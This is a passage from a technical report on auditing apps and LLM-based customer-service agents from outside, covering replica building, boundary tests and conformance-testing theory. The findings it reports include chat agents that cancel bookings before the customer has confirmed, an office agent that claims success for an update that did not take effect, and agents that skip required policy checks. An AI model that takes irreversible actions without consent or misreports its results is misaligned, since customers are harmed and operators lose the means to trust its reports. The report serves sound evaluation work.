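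The size of Trace2World's lead is uncertain. The researchers built their own versions of the rival systems, limited each to six hours per app and counted unfinished work as failure. In the original PhoneWorld, people compare the replica with the real app, but here a language model did so. On the other hand, the rivals used a newer language model than the one that built Trace2World's models of the apps. When human annotators relabelled the results, Trace2World scored 93.5% and GUI-GENESIS 63.6%, so the ranking does not depend on the automated reviewer.

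All 200 workflows came from the recordings that Trace2World had used to build the replicas, and all had already passed its replay check. About one in ten still failed when another reviewer looked. Because the same recordings were used to build and judge the replicas, the 91.1% measures how well a replica reproduces recorded behaviour, not how often it would match the real app on a new sequence of taps.

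### Tests from the builder or from the recordings

Software developers often test a program with checks they wrote themselves, but for an inferred model this can hide a misunderstanding. If the builder mistakenly thinks one tap disables quick pay, the replica will work that way and the builder's test will pass.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a second set of replicas from the same recordings in the same way, except that they used tests generated from the builder's own interpretation instead of comparing the replicas with the recordings. Because only one thing changed, this comparison is cleaner than the one with rival systems.

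| Result | Checked against the recordings | Checked against the builder's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows accepted at the first attempt | 74.6% | 82.4% |
| Endpoints reached in the later test | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| All six checks passed in the later test | 91.1% | 79.1% |

The self-checked replicas passed their own tests more easily but were less faithful. Both sets reached nearly every endpoint, so an endpoint test would not have revealed the difference.

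A further experiment shows that the recording helps a language model find defects in a replica. The researchers gave the model 400 runs of replicas, half of which contained known defects. It found 43.2% of the defects from the runs alone and 68.4% when it also had the original recordings. Detailed instructions for comparing the two raised this to 86.0%. The model also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 20 of the 200 clean runs instead of 42.

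Correcting a model can also break it. The repair programs made 1,884 edits across the 50 apps, and 233 of them damaged a workflow that had worked before. Most of that damage would have gone unnoticed if the researchers had not rerun the affected workflows from the beginning. An auditor who changes an inferred machine after a failed test should likewise rerun, from the beginning, the tests that the machine passed earlier.

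The strongest evidence about the real apps comes from agents the researchers trained in the two sets of replicas. They tested each agent on 100 tasks, once in the replicas and once on real phones. Half the tasks used new items or starting conditions, and the other half were workflows the agents had not trained on.

| Replicas used for training | Gain in the replicas | Gain on real phones | Share of the gain retained |
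|---|---|---|---|
| Checked against the recordings | 16.7 points | 15.7 points | 94.0% |
| Checked against the builder's own tests | 17.7 points | 9.7 points | 54.7% |

An agent trained in the self-checked replicas appeared to improve slightly more than the other agent, but almost half of its improvement disappeared on real phones. In 18.3% of its attempts, it succeeded in the replica and failed on the phone, compared with 10.0% for the other agent. It had apparently learned some behaviour that worked only in the replica.

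In this test the real app decided whether an agent had succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on the recordings as the 91.1% does. But 94.0% is the share of a training gain that carried over, not the share of transitions that were right. An agent can complete a task on both systems without using the transition where they differ. The phone test also left out irreversible actions, for good reason, but those are the ones an auditor most wants to check.

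### Paths that nobody recorded

Agents practising in the replicas sometimes completed a task by a path that none of the recordings contained. Wang and colleagues examined 611 such attempts and judged 486 (79.5%) equivalent to what the recordings supported. Of these 486 paths, 402 already worked in the replica, and the pipeline assembled the other 84 from steps the model supported. The remaining 125 attempts were ambiguous, invalid or unresolved, and the researchers kept them out of the replica's scope.

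Setting 125 attempts aside is a sensible precaution, since all of them had reached the end of the task and a less careful method might have accepted them. But the 79.5% doesn't measure accuracy on unrecorded behaviour. It counts attempts, so a shortcut that agents took 50 times counts 50 times, and it leaves out every attempt that failed to finish. Most importantly, the study doesn't describe trying any of these paths on the real apps, so "equivalent" means consistent with the recordings and the model.

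The booking assistant shows how such a judgement can go wrong. Suppose each recording contains one cancellation, in which the assistant asks for confirmation and the user says yes. An agent then cancels four bookings in a row in the replica, confirming each one. The recordings support every step, so a reviewer could reasonably accept the whole path. But the real assistant keeps a count that no screen shows, and it would carry out the fourth cancellation without asking. When a system keeps a hidden count like this, evidence for each step separately does not show that the sequence is right.

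The researchers also varied the number of recordings for the ten test apps. With 100 recordings in total, the models supported 270 routes through the apps, and with 290 they supported 512. The share of workflows that passed all six checks hardly changed, going from 92.6% to 91.1%, so the extra recordings did not make the models much less accurate. But each model was tested only on workflows from its own recordings, so missing routes could not lower the score. The number of routes nearly doubled, which suggests that 100 recordings had left much of the apps unexplored, and 290 may have done so too.

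An auditor can get a more informative figure from the same kind of data by building the model from some of the recordings and replaying the rest. The report should separate two kinds of failure. The model is incomplete if a button in the replica does nothing where the recording continues. It is wrong if the replica responds differently from the recording, and other conclusions that rely on the same rule then become doubtful.

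Testing on held-back recordings cannot reveal behaviour that no recording contains, and Trace2World's selection of recordings makes some gaps likely. A recording qualified only if there was evidence that the person had completed the task. The recordings include some mistakes that people corrected, but a workflow that ended with a declined card or a locked account did not qualify. The pipeline also set aside taps that had no effect, about 2.6% of the 16,472 recorded frames, before inferring the model. Neither choice matters much when the goal is to teach an agent to finish ordinary tasks.

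For an audit, a tap with no effect can be the most useful step in a recording, because it may show a safeguard working. If "Pay" does nothing until the customer has accepted the terms, a recording of someone pressing "Pay" too early is the evidence for that rule. An auditor who commissions recordings should ask people to try things that ought to fail, such as paying without accepting the terms, closing a confirmation halfway through or using an expired voucher, and should keep the recordings whether or not the app blocks these attempts.

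## Mapping the workflow of a conversational agent from outside

A chat agent has no screens to record, but a program can hold conversations with it and use earlier conversations to choose the next one. Lin and colleagues' tester, AgentEval, does this using only the chat window. It looks for what they call workflow boundaries, points where a correct agent must check something before continuing, such as the caller's identity or the customer's consent.

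The researchers tried AgentEval on four customer-service agents from the public test suite τ³-bench, one each for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. All four ran on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. A reset in this suite also restores the database, so a cancelled booking comes back.

### Twelve short conversations

AgentEval uses a language model in two roles during exploration. As planner it sets an objective for each session, and as driver it writes the customer's messages. The first four sessions follow a fixed schedule:

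1. One session asks what the agent can do and what information it needs.
2. Two sessions carry an ordinary task through to the end.
3. One session repeats an earlier request, perhaps slightly reworded, to see whether the agent asks for the same information and reaches the same outcome.

For the other eight sessions, the planner reads all the conversations so far and picks something they have barely covered. Each session has at most six turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. The bank's agent offers more services, so it gets 16 sessions of up to ten turns.

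Six turns are one too few to reveal the booking assistant's hidden counter.

### From replies to a graph

After the exploration, a language model reads all the sessions, draws up a list of labels, and uses them to mark what the customer and the agent did in each turn. For example, "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label. AgentEval then builds a directly-follows graph with the agent's labels as nodes, and marks each arrow with what the customer did in between. Like the other directly-follows graphs in this report, this graph cannot represent hidden state.

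Lin and colleagues' airline graph has 46 activities (their name for the nodes) and 54 transitions. A run of the standard size, twelve sessions of six turns, contains at most 72 replies and 60 steps from one reply to the next. If the graph came from such a run, at least 48 of its 54 transitions occurred only once. An auditor can use it as a list of what happened, but not to judge how regularly those things happen. Lin and colleagues need only the list, because they use the graph to choose where to test. They point out that the graph does not show whether a reply is correct.

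### Replaying a route and changing one step

AgentEval writes up to 50 functional tests and up to 50 boundary tests. A functional test repeats a task that the agent completed during exploration and compares the outcome, including any stated prices, with the recorded one. A boundary test departs from the recordings. To write boundary tests, a language model goes through the graph's nodes a few at a time and looks for ways to disrupt the conversation near each one. If a disruption needs earlier turns, the test first replays the route to that node.

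| What happened in the recording | What the test changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer says yes after the agent asks for confirmation | The customer says yes before the agent has asked | Ask for confirmation first |
| The agent refuses to cancel an ineligible booking | The customer insists | Refuse again |
| The agent looks up a booking, then shows its details | The customer asks for details of "my reservation" before any lookup | Ask which one, or look it up first |

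The agent's wording varies, so a language model plays the customer during the test and adapts its messages to the agent's replies. A separate language model judges the finished conversation as pass, fail or inconclusive. Exploring an agent, writing the boundary tests and running them took 0.6 to 1.8 hours and roughly 1,100 to 2,100 language model calls.

### Confirmation steps that the agents could skip

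In every exploration session behind the cancellation example, the airline agent reported a cancellation only after the customer confirmed it. But in a boundary test, it cancelled the $8,872 booking from the first section without asking for confirmation. The shop's agent made a similar mistake when it cancelled a $360.55 order before asking for confirmation. When the customer declined, the agent replied that the cancellation could not be undone.

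The agent did take the confirmation step shown in the graph, but nothing forced it to. A rule like this may exist only as an instruction in the agent's prompt, which a language model follows most of the time, whereas a check in a tool's code runs on every call. Someone who sees only the chat window can't distinguish the two until the agent breaks the rule.

If an agent skips the confirmation question only occasionally, a few exploration sessions will usually miss this, and the graph will show no route around the question. An auditor who wants to report that the agent requires confirmation should therefore run the same boundary tests many times. A single genuine failure disproves the claim. If every test passes, the auditor can only put a limit on how often failures are likely to occur.

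### Checking the results against the source code

To measure how much AgentEval missed, Lin and colleagues gave another language model, GLM-5.2, the source code, policy, database and tool calls, which the tester could not see. GLM-5.2 compared the functional tests with a handwritten list of 145 documented behaviours and counted the different boundaries that the boundary tests covered. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

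| Agent | Documented behaviours | Share covered by functional tests | Distinct boundaries tested | False-alarm rate of boundary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 39 | 0.95 | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Shop | 31 | 0.95 | 42.6 | 0.04 |
| Telephone company | 30 | 0.87 | 38.8 | 0.04 |
| Bank | 45 | 0.72 | 42.4 | 0.07 |

Covering 95% of the documented behaviours after twelve short conversations is a good result. But the score counts only documented behaviours, so missing an undocumented rule like the booking assistant's counter would not lower it. The study also does not score the graph itself, for example by the share of its transitions that are correct.

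The boundary counts are harder to interpret because nobody listed all the boundaries that each agent has. A count of 46 could be most of them or a small part. With at most 50 boundary tests, the count could not have gone much higher. Two tests of the same rule also count separately if they disturb it in different ways, so the count can exceed the number of rules tested. The researchers compared the reviewer's work with a human expert's on only one task, deciding which documented behaviours 26 airline tests covered.

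The false-alarm rates are low, but they are shares of the runs in which the agent behaved correctly, and such runs are so common that even a low rate can produce as many false alarms as real faults. The reviewer accepted 81 failed boundary tests as faults of the agents, and the researchers confirmed 43 of them by hand. In *AdaT²*, a follow-up by largely the same group, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AgentEval to compare it with a newer tester. A human expert examined 18 valid boundary tests from the rebuilt version that had ended in a fail verdict and confirmed a fault in six. Anyone who receives a list of failures from such a tool should therefore read each transcript before relying on the list. In the original study, the researchers also compared the runs with the agents' tool calls, which an outsider usually cannot see.

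### How much the graph helps

A language model could also write boundary tests directly from the recorded conversations, without a graph. Lin and colleagues compared that approach with two that use the graph. In the first, the model also received a text summary of the graph. In the second, which is AgentEval's method, it also had to write tests for each node in turn. The table gives the number of distinct boundaries covered, with the standard deviation over five repetitions.

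| Agent | Conversations only | With a summary of the graph | With nodes as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.4 ± 3.8 | 41.0 ± 6.4 | 46.0 ± 6.2 |
| Shop | 36.2 ± 3.1 | 35.6 ± 6.7 | 42.6 ± 6.2 |
| Telephone company | 38.2 ± 5.8 | 36.8 ± 5.2 | 38.8 ± 4.1 |
| Bank | 39.0 ± 4.1 | 37.4 ± 3.0 | 42.4 ± 3.4 |

Compared with conversations alone, node targets added 9.6 boundaries for the airline, 6.4 for the shop, 3.4 for the bank and 0.6 for the telephone company. Only the airline's gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The shop's gain is borderline, the bank's is no larger than the standard deviations, and the telephone company's is negligible. Compared with the graph summary, node targets added 2.0 to 7.0 boundaries, and the gains for the airline and the telephone company are smaller than the standard deviations.

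Still, node targets gave the highest average for all four agents. If the three methods were equally good, a given method would have about a 1 in 81 chance of coming first all four times, so the graph probably helps a little. The fixed schedule for the first four sessions made even less difference. It raised the share of documented behaviours covered by about 0.03 for three agents and lowered it by about the same amount for the shop.

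Covering more boundaries did not clearly lead to finding more faults. In a fourth variant, the language model disturbed the conversation at a randomly chosen turn. This variant covered the fewest boundaries for every agent, between 28.0 and 36.2. It still exposed 7.8 confirmed faults per repetition across the four agents, compared with 8.6 for AgentEval, 6.4 for the variant using conversations alone and 4.2 for the one using the graph summary. These fault counts are too small to rank the methods, but they are a reason not to use boundary counts to measure how many faults a tester will find.

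### Faults planted on purpose

The four agents had few real faults, so Lin and colleagues planted some. They edited single replies in recorded conversations, and the judge detected the error in an average of 74.3 of the 89 edited conversations. They also altered the agents themselves, and the tests detected an average of 28.0 of the 32 agents with a changed policy rule and 17.0 of the 29 with a tool that returned or wrote wrong data.

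Faulty tools were harder to catch partly because the agents compensated for them. The shop's agent often worked out the right value from the rest of the conversation and gave it to the customer. Sometimes it detected the tool's wrong result and transferred the customer to a person, and the judge then returned "inconclusive".

The researchers put each fault in a rule or tool that an existing test used, and only where the fault could show in the conversation. The score of 28 out of 32 therefore measures how well the tests detect faults in rules and tools they already use. For the AdaT² study, Lin and colleagues chose eight policy faults per agent before running any test on the faulty agents. The rebuilt AgentEval caught five of eight for the airline and two of eight for the shop, compared with averages of 6.4 and 7.8 in the original study. The rebuilding, a different judge and a stricter definition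 of a catch may explain some of the drop. But AgentEval missed three airline faults mainly because few or none of its tests involved the changed rule.

One cause is that a single node can cover several rules. A node for processing an exchange may involve a dozen conditions, and the language model has to guess which one to test and what the agent should do. In 22% to 36% of the rebuilt AgentEval's tests, the expected behaviour did not come from the agent's prompt, code or knowledge base. Most of these behaviours were ordinary good manners in conversation, such as asking for a missing value. An auditor should not report a failure on any of these tests as a breach of the operator's rules.

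AdaT² replaces the nodes with statements that a language model extracts from the agent's replies, such as the airline agent's statement that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. AdaT² combines the statement with an instruction for changing the test, such as having the customer approve only part of a proposed change. It caught all eight airline faults and four of the eight shop faults, using more than three times as many tests as AgentEval. Neither tester caught the other four shop faults, one of which changed the reasons for which customers may cancel an order.

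Both testers checked both sides of fewer than a quarter of their boundaries. This is a serious gap, because an agent that refuses every request will pass any test where refusal is the correct response. To find out whether the airline agent applies the cabin rule, an auditor has to request a change the rule allows as well as one it forbids.

### What the conversation leaves out

AgentEval cannot detect a database change that never appears in a reply. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that silently alters a refund. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do office work, describes a similar failure. A user wanted an automatic email reply switched off. The agent sent "False" as text instead of as a logical value. The system treats any text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The agent reported success and cited the update time as evidence.

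A skipped check can be just as hard to see. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined runs that ended correctly and counted the changes the agent made without first looking up something the policy required. For a baseline agent, these were 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. If a booking is eligible for cancellation, the customer sees a normal cancellation whether or not the agent checked. To detect the skipped check, a tester who can only chat has to use a booking that should fail it.

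AgentEval can also record a wrong value as correct, because its functional tests take their expected values from the exploration. One of these tests found that the shop's agent had stated a price difference of $7.01 when the true difference was $8.01. If the agent had made the same mistake during exploration, $7.01 would have become the expected value, and the test would later have failed an agent that gave the right answer. Repeating the question in several sessions exposes only errors that vary between sessions. To detect a constant error, the auditor needs another source, such as the published prices or the order page of a test account.

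A language model also plays every customer, and real customers behave differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) attributed 48.9% of task failures to the agent when the customer was simulated, but only 24.5% when the customer was a person. Agents used wrong details in their actions at a rate of 32.2% with simulated customers and 23.2% to 45.8% with people, depending on the group. The rate was highest for speakers of African American English. An auditor should therefore include some sessions with people from the groups the agent serves.

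### Testers for other chatbots and with other access

Researchers already had tools for testing task-based chatbots, which help customers do things like book appointments. On platforms such as Google's Dialogflow or the open-source Rasa, a developer specifies the goals a customer may have, sample phrases for each goal, and the possible conversation flows. Botium, a widely used testing tool, builds test conversations from these specifications. Charm rewords Botium's tests to check whether the chatbot still interprets them correctly.

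*Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTG, a tool that runs each conversation and records the actual replies as the expected ones. On seven chatbots, 95% of its tests were correct, compared with 82% for Charm and 61% for Botium. CTG also cleans up between tests, for example by deleting appointments it made. But it needs the chatbot's definition files, and like AgentEval it can record a wrong reply as the right one.

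Researchers plant faults in chatbots too, to measure how well such tests find them. Clerissi, Masserini and Micucci (2025), in *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, did this on both platforms and exposed weaknesses in Botium's tests. Clerissi and Micucci (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, conclude from such preliminary experiments that existing tools mostly test a single request and its reply, and handle varying replies poorly. A test with only one exchange cannot check even the booking assistant's confirmation step, which takes two. The two researchers have announced a comparison of five tools on 45 chatbots.

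One of those five tools, Tracer, is the closest forerunner of AgentEval. *Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles* (Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tracer uses a language model to explore a deployed chatbot from outside and build a model of its functions, which then guides simulated customers. By default, Tracer runs three sessions of up to eight turns each, according to its documentation (*TRACER*, PyPI). In the documentation's example of a pizza chatbot, arrows lead from ordering a pizza to ordering drinks. A language model works out these dependencies from the conversations, so an arrow may be an inference. In AgentEval's graph, every arrow joins two replies that followed each other in a recorded session, although a language model chose their labels. An auditor given a workflow graph as evidence should ask how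 the tool produced the arrows.

Logs of past customer conversations are another possible source. *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (2025) extracts workflows from such logs, but notes that the conversations usually cover only some of the rules.

Other testers need help from the operator. *IntellAgent* (2025) generates test scenarios from a graph of the policies in the agent's system prompt. The program in *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) reads the agent's source code and interviews the developer before it starts testing. It finished in 20 to 30 minutes, while a round with ten human annotators took ten days. It found problems that the annotators had not systematically tested for, but missed five annotators' complaints about the tone of a travel-planning agent.

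An operator can also enforce a rule while the chatbot runs. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) connects the chatbot to a monitor that compares each request and planned action with a handwritten protocol and blocks any that break it. In the booking assistant, such a monitor could stop every cancellation the user has not confirmed, including the fourth.

An auditor who cannot get that much access should at least ask for the text of the policy. The auditor could then compare its rules with the boundary tests and report which rules no test had reached.

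## Testing for states that the traces never reached

A policy document may not mention a rule like the booking assistant's counter. An auditor who has a model and can still use the system can look for such rules with conformance tests, which are input sequences used in place of an equivalence query. A failed test proves the model wrong, but the conclusion is less clear when every test passes.

### Why no finite set of tests is enough

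Suppose an auditor runs thousands of tests on the booking assistant, the longest with 50 messages, and the two-state model predicts every output correctly. An assistant that stops asking after 25 cancellations instead of three would produce the same outputs in every test. Completing 25 cancellations takes 50 messages, so the first request that gets a different answer is message 51.

The same trick works against any finite set of tests. As Vaandrager and Melse (2025) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has N inputs, a system can match the model for N inputs and behave differently from then on. Longer tests only raise N. So anyone who claims that tests have shown a model is correct is also assuming something about the system.

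Even a small system can take many attempts to test. Moore's example was a combination lock. Suppose a lock has ten buttons, opens when someone presses the right five in a row, and returns to its starting state after any wrong press. It needs only five states, one for each number of correct presses so far, from zero to four. Until it opens, every press gets the output "closed", so a model with a single state fits every failed attempt. There are 100,000 possible codes, and ruling one out doesn't help narrow down the rest. Making the code one press longer adds one state and multiplies the number of codes by ten.

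Testers state their assumption as a fault domain, the set of systems that the real one might be. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if it exposes every system in the domain that differs from the model. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) uses the most common domain, which contains every state machine with the given inputs and outputs and at most m states, counting only reachable, distinguishable states. It also assumes that the tester can reliably reset the system before each test.

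### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a practical way to build complete suites in the 1970s, now called the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a short account of it. The tester first takes two sets of input sequences from the model:

- An access sequence for each state leads there from the start. In the booking assistant's two-state model, the empty sequence reaches Idle and r reaches Pending.
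- Distinguishing sequences get different outputs in different states, so that at least one of them separates any two states. Here y is enough, because it cancels a booking in Pending and does nothing in Idle.

Each test then has three parts. An access sequence takes the system to a known state, up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs follow, and a distinguishing sequence shows which of the model's states the system now resembles. The suite covers every possible sequence of the middle inputs. If the system passes the whole suite and has at most k more states than the model, the two behave identically in sessions of any length.

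It may seem surprising that finitely many tests can settle this, but the proof is short. Suppose the system passes.

1. The access sequences lead to as many different states in the real system as the model has, because the distinguishing sequences got different outputs after them.
2. At most k states are left. The shortest route from the known states to any of these passes through each leftover state at most once, so it takes at most k inputs. The tests therefore visit every state of the real system.
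3. In each of those states, the outputs of the distinguishing sequences match exactly one state of the model, which becomes its partner.
4. The one additional input, the reason for k + 1 instead of k, checks every transition out of every state. The output has to match, and the distinguishing sequences afterwards have to show that the system moved to the partner of the model's next state.

Any session is a series of such transitions. Since each one keeps the system and the model in step, no session can separate them.

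The cost lies in the middle part. With n access sequences, w distinguishing sequences and l inputs, the suite has at most

n × w × (1 + l + l² + … + l^(k+1))

tests, so each additional state multiplies its size by about l. For the two-state model of the booking assistant, n is 2 and w is 1:

| k | Tests with 3 inputs | Tests with 20 inputs | Exposes the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 42 | no |
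| 1 | 26 | 842 | no |
| 2 | 80 | 16,842 | no |
| 3 | 242 | 336,842 | no |
| 4 | 728 | 6,736,842 | no |
| 5 | 2,186 | 134,736,842 | yes |

The real assistant has seven states, five more than the model, so the guarantee applies from k = 5. The test that fails is r, y, r, y, r, y, r, y, because the assistant responds to the seventh input with a cancellation where the model predicts a question. An auditor who stopped at k = 4 would see 728 tests pass and still have a wrong model. The longest tests at k = 4 have seven inputs and all end in y, but the only seven-input session that separates the two machines ends in r.

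Many of the 2,186 tests are the beginnings of longer ones, so 1,215 sessions with 9,234 messages in total cover them all. This costs about $185 and takes 26 hours with one sandbox, at the two cents and ten seconds per message assumed in the earlier query budget. With 20 inputs, the tests would cost about $19 million and take 15 years with 20 sandboxes.

After the failed test, the learner builds the seven-state model, which also needs testing. This model has seven access sequences and needs two distinguishing sequences (`y` and `r y r y r`), so another search with k = 5 takes up to 15,302 tests. None of these tests contains more than 12 cancellations, so they would miss a further rule that took effect after 20.

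Larger models need more distinguishing sequences, and two variants of the W-method save effort by not running all of them after every test. The Wp-method runs the full set after up to k of the middle inputs, but after the last one it runs only the sequences that identify the state the model predicts. The HSI-method uses a smaller set for each state throughout, chosen so that the sets for any two states share a sequence that separates those states. For the two-state booking model, all three methods produce the same suite because y is the only distinguishing sequence.

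A tester can skip many more tests when errors end the session. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* proves that a tester can stop each test after the first permanent error and still have a complete suite, provided the real system returns only errors from then on. Suppose 15 of an agent's 20 inputs always make it close the chat. With k = 5, the number of sessions falls from more than 120 million to fewer than 150,000. If the agent sometimes resumes a chat that it has declared closed, the guarantee no longer applies.

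The boundary tests that Lin and colleagues generate for chat agents also replay a route to a known point and then depart from it. But a language model chooses how to depart, and the tests don't follow up with a distinguishing sequence to identify the agent's resulting state. Such tests take far less work and can target likely faults, but passing them doesn't rule out any particular class of systems.

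### Limiting the distance instead of the number of states

The weak point of the W-method's guarantee is the limit on the number of states, which an outsider has no sensible way to set. Adding one on/off variable to a program can double the number of states. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) calls such a limit typically unrealistic.

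Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance. Their fault domain contains every system, however many states it has, in which each state can be reached by following one of the access sequences with at most k more inputs. The proof above used the number of states only to show that the tests visit every state. The new assumption guarantees this directly, and the rest of the proof still holds. The same suite is therefore complete for a much larger set of systems than its inventors claimed. They prove this for the Wp-method, which includes the W-method as a special case, and for the HSI-method.

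For the booking assistant, the suite with k = 5 was known to cover systems with up to seven states, but under the new assumption it covers systems with up to 607. Vaandrager and Melse's example is a model of FreeBSD's code for internet connections, which has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the old domain includes systems with up to 57 states, and the new one includes systems with up to 9,309.

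The gain is greatest for systems with many independent settings. Suppose the booking assistant had no counter but three hidden on/off settings, such as "notify by text message", each with an input that switches it. The settings have eight combinations, so the two states would become 16. Every state would be within three inputs of Idle or Pending, so k = 3 would be enough, which takes 3,110 tests with six inputs. Setting k to the number of additional states, 14, would take more than a trillion tests.

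Ten such settings would multiply the states by 1,024 and still keep every state within ten inputs. That makes k = 10 a believable assumption, but with 13 inputs the suite would have about 3.9 trillion tests. Limiting the distance extends the guarantee to more systems but doesn't shrink the suite for a given k. It also doesn't help with the hidden counter, because Idle-3 lies five inputs beyond r (y, r, y, r, y) and the auditor needs k = 5 whichever way the domain is defined. Both definitions handle counters and combination locks badly, because these systems have a few hidden states at the end of a long route.

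Vaandrager and Melse also show that three other well-known methods, H, SPY and SPYH, do not always cover the larger domain. All three produce smaller suites by relying more heavily on the limit on states. For example, SPY can use that limit to prove that two histories lead to the same state of the real system and then run a continuation after only one of them, but the proof may fail without the limit.

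One counterexample is a turnstile with two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. SPYH produces five tests that expose every faulty turnstile with up to three states. A faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests, even though each of its extra states is one input away from a known state. The input sequence coin, push, coin, push would have exposed it. An auditor told that a model passed a complete test suite should therefore ask which method produced the suite and what k was.

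Vaandrager and Melse call it an important open question how often real faults lie within a small k of the known states. To help choose k, an auditor can ask the operator for every counter, retry limit and threshold in the harness. For instance, if the limit is three failed identity checks, the auditor can estimate how many inputs a test needs to get past it.

### Random sessions

A tester can also choose inputs at random. If each of seven inputs is equally likely to be r, y or n, about one session in 2,187 will match r, y, r, y, r, y, r. A 95% chance of seeing that sequence at least once takes about 6,550 sessions. The systematic suite takes 1,215 and is certain to expose the rule if the system always responds the same way to the same inputs.

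Longer sessions reverse the comparison. With random inputs, a completed cancellation takes nine messages on average, and the fourth request arrives after an average of 30 messages. About 59% of random 30-message sessions get that far, so four of them (120 messages) have a 97% chance of exposing the hidden rule. Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll ran 1,000 random sequences of 10 to 50 commands on each bank card, which would almost certainly expose a counter like this one.

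Random sessions do so well here because the counter keeps its value whatever else the customer does. If any other input reset it to zero, the assistant would work like a combination lock, and the seven inputs would have to occur in a row. A random 30-message session would then contain them with a probability of at most 1.1%.

The number of inputs matters less for random sessions too. With 20 inputs, 17 of which don't affect cancellations, a random session reaches the fourth request after 200 messages on average, whereas the systematic suite has 135 million tests. Some agents end a chat after a certain number of turns, though, and a failure at message 180 takes more work to trace.

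Random testing isn't always better, however. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Felix Hübner, Wen-ling Huang and Jan Peleska on a train's speed monitor and an airbag controller with planted faults. Test suites from the W- and Wp-methods found significantly more of the faults than conventional random testing, even when the faulty system lay outside the domain the suites were designed for.

An auditor can combine test suites with random sessions. Vaandrager suggests learning and testing with several smaller sets of inputs, because the number of inputs is what makes test suites so large. For the booking assistant with 20 inputs, the auditor could run the suite with k = 5 on r, y and n alone, the suite with k = 1 on all 20, and then a few hundred long random sessions. The two suites take about 2,000 sessions in total. This plan would still miss a hidden state that can be reached only through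 an unusual order of several inputs other than r, y and n.

An auditor who cares about one rule can check it before the model is complete. In black-box checking, a program searches each intermediate model for a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule, then tries that sequence on the real system. If the system doesn't break the rule, the model was wrong there, and the learner corrects it. A monitor also checks every output the system produces during learning. Pellen and colleagues tested this on 77 models of network protocols and controllers. Where the full model could be learned, black-box checking found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the finished model. On one difficult set of benchmarks, it found 94% of the violations even though the full models could not be learned.

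This method can suggest a test for a violation only if the model contains that violation. The booking assistant's two-state model contains no cancellation without a yes, so searching it suggests no tests. The program has to fall back on conformance tests, although the monitor would report the violation as soon as one of them included a fourth request. The benchmark results may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Pellen and colleagues simulated each system from a model that earlier researchers had learned, and the simulation left out any state those researchers had missed.

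### What a statistical guarantee covers

Random testing also supports a guarantee that needs no limit on states or distance. Angluin showed that a learner can replace each equivalence query with a random sample of sessions and still make a statistical claim about the result, as *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) explains. The claim is that the model is "probably approximately correct", or PAC for short. It involves three choices:

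- a distribution D, the procedure that generates the random sessions;
- an error ε, the largest acceptable share of sessions from D on which the model and the system disagree;
- a risk δ, the acceptable chance that the learner ends up with a model that is worse than that.

*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) gives the number of samples for the i-th model that a learner proposes as

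n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2).

By the same reasoning as for the number of traces in passive learning, a model that is wrong on more than a share ε of sessions has a chance below e^(−εn) of agreeing with n independent sessions. Testing the i-th model on n(i) sessions lowers this bound to δ/2^i. The total risk of accepting such a model therefore stays below δ, however many models the learner proposes, because δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first model has to agree with 369 sessions, the second with 439 and the tenth with 993.

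These numbers are small, and the formula includes neither the size of the alphabet nor the number of states. But the guarantee holds only for sessions drawn from D. The table shows how the wrong two-state model would do in its first check under four distributions.

| Source of the sessions | Share on which the model is wrong | Chance of passing 369 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, 7 per session | 0.046% | 84% |
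| Random inputs, 30 per session | 59% | practically none |
| Customers, if one in 10,000 requests a fourth cancellation | 0.01% | 96% |
| Travel agents who each cancel at least four bookings | 100% | none |

In the first and third rows, the model would probably pass, and the guarantee would be true because the model is wrong on far fewer than 1% of those sessions. To rule the model out with random seven-input sessions, an auditor would have to set ε below 1 in 2,187, which takes about 8,100 sessions.

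Like the bound for passive learning, the guarantee does not cover people who behave differently from the sample. A customer who has read online that the fourth cancellation goes through without a question can produce that session every time. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) applies PAC learning to Sancus, a security architecture for small processors, and its theorem requires that a state machine can express the system's behaviour and that the sampling follows D. "99% accurate with 95% confidence" means little without the procedure that generated the sessions, so an auditor should publish that procedure along with ε and δ.

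An equivalence query, by contrast, would confirm that the inferred machine is exactly right. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) stresses this difference. It matters for claims that something never happens, because a model that is right on 99% of sessions can be wrong about every session in which the assistant cancels without asking.

### When the agent's replies vary

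The proof for the W-method assumes that running a test once shows how the system responds to that sequence of inputs. An agent built on a language model may respond differently on the next run, so a single run can produce a false pass or a false failure.

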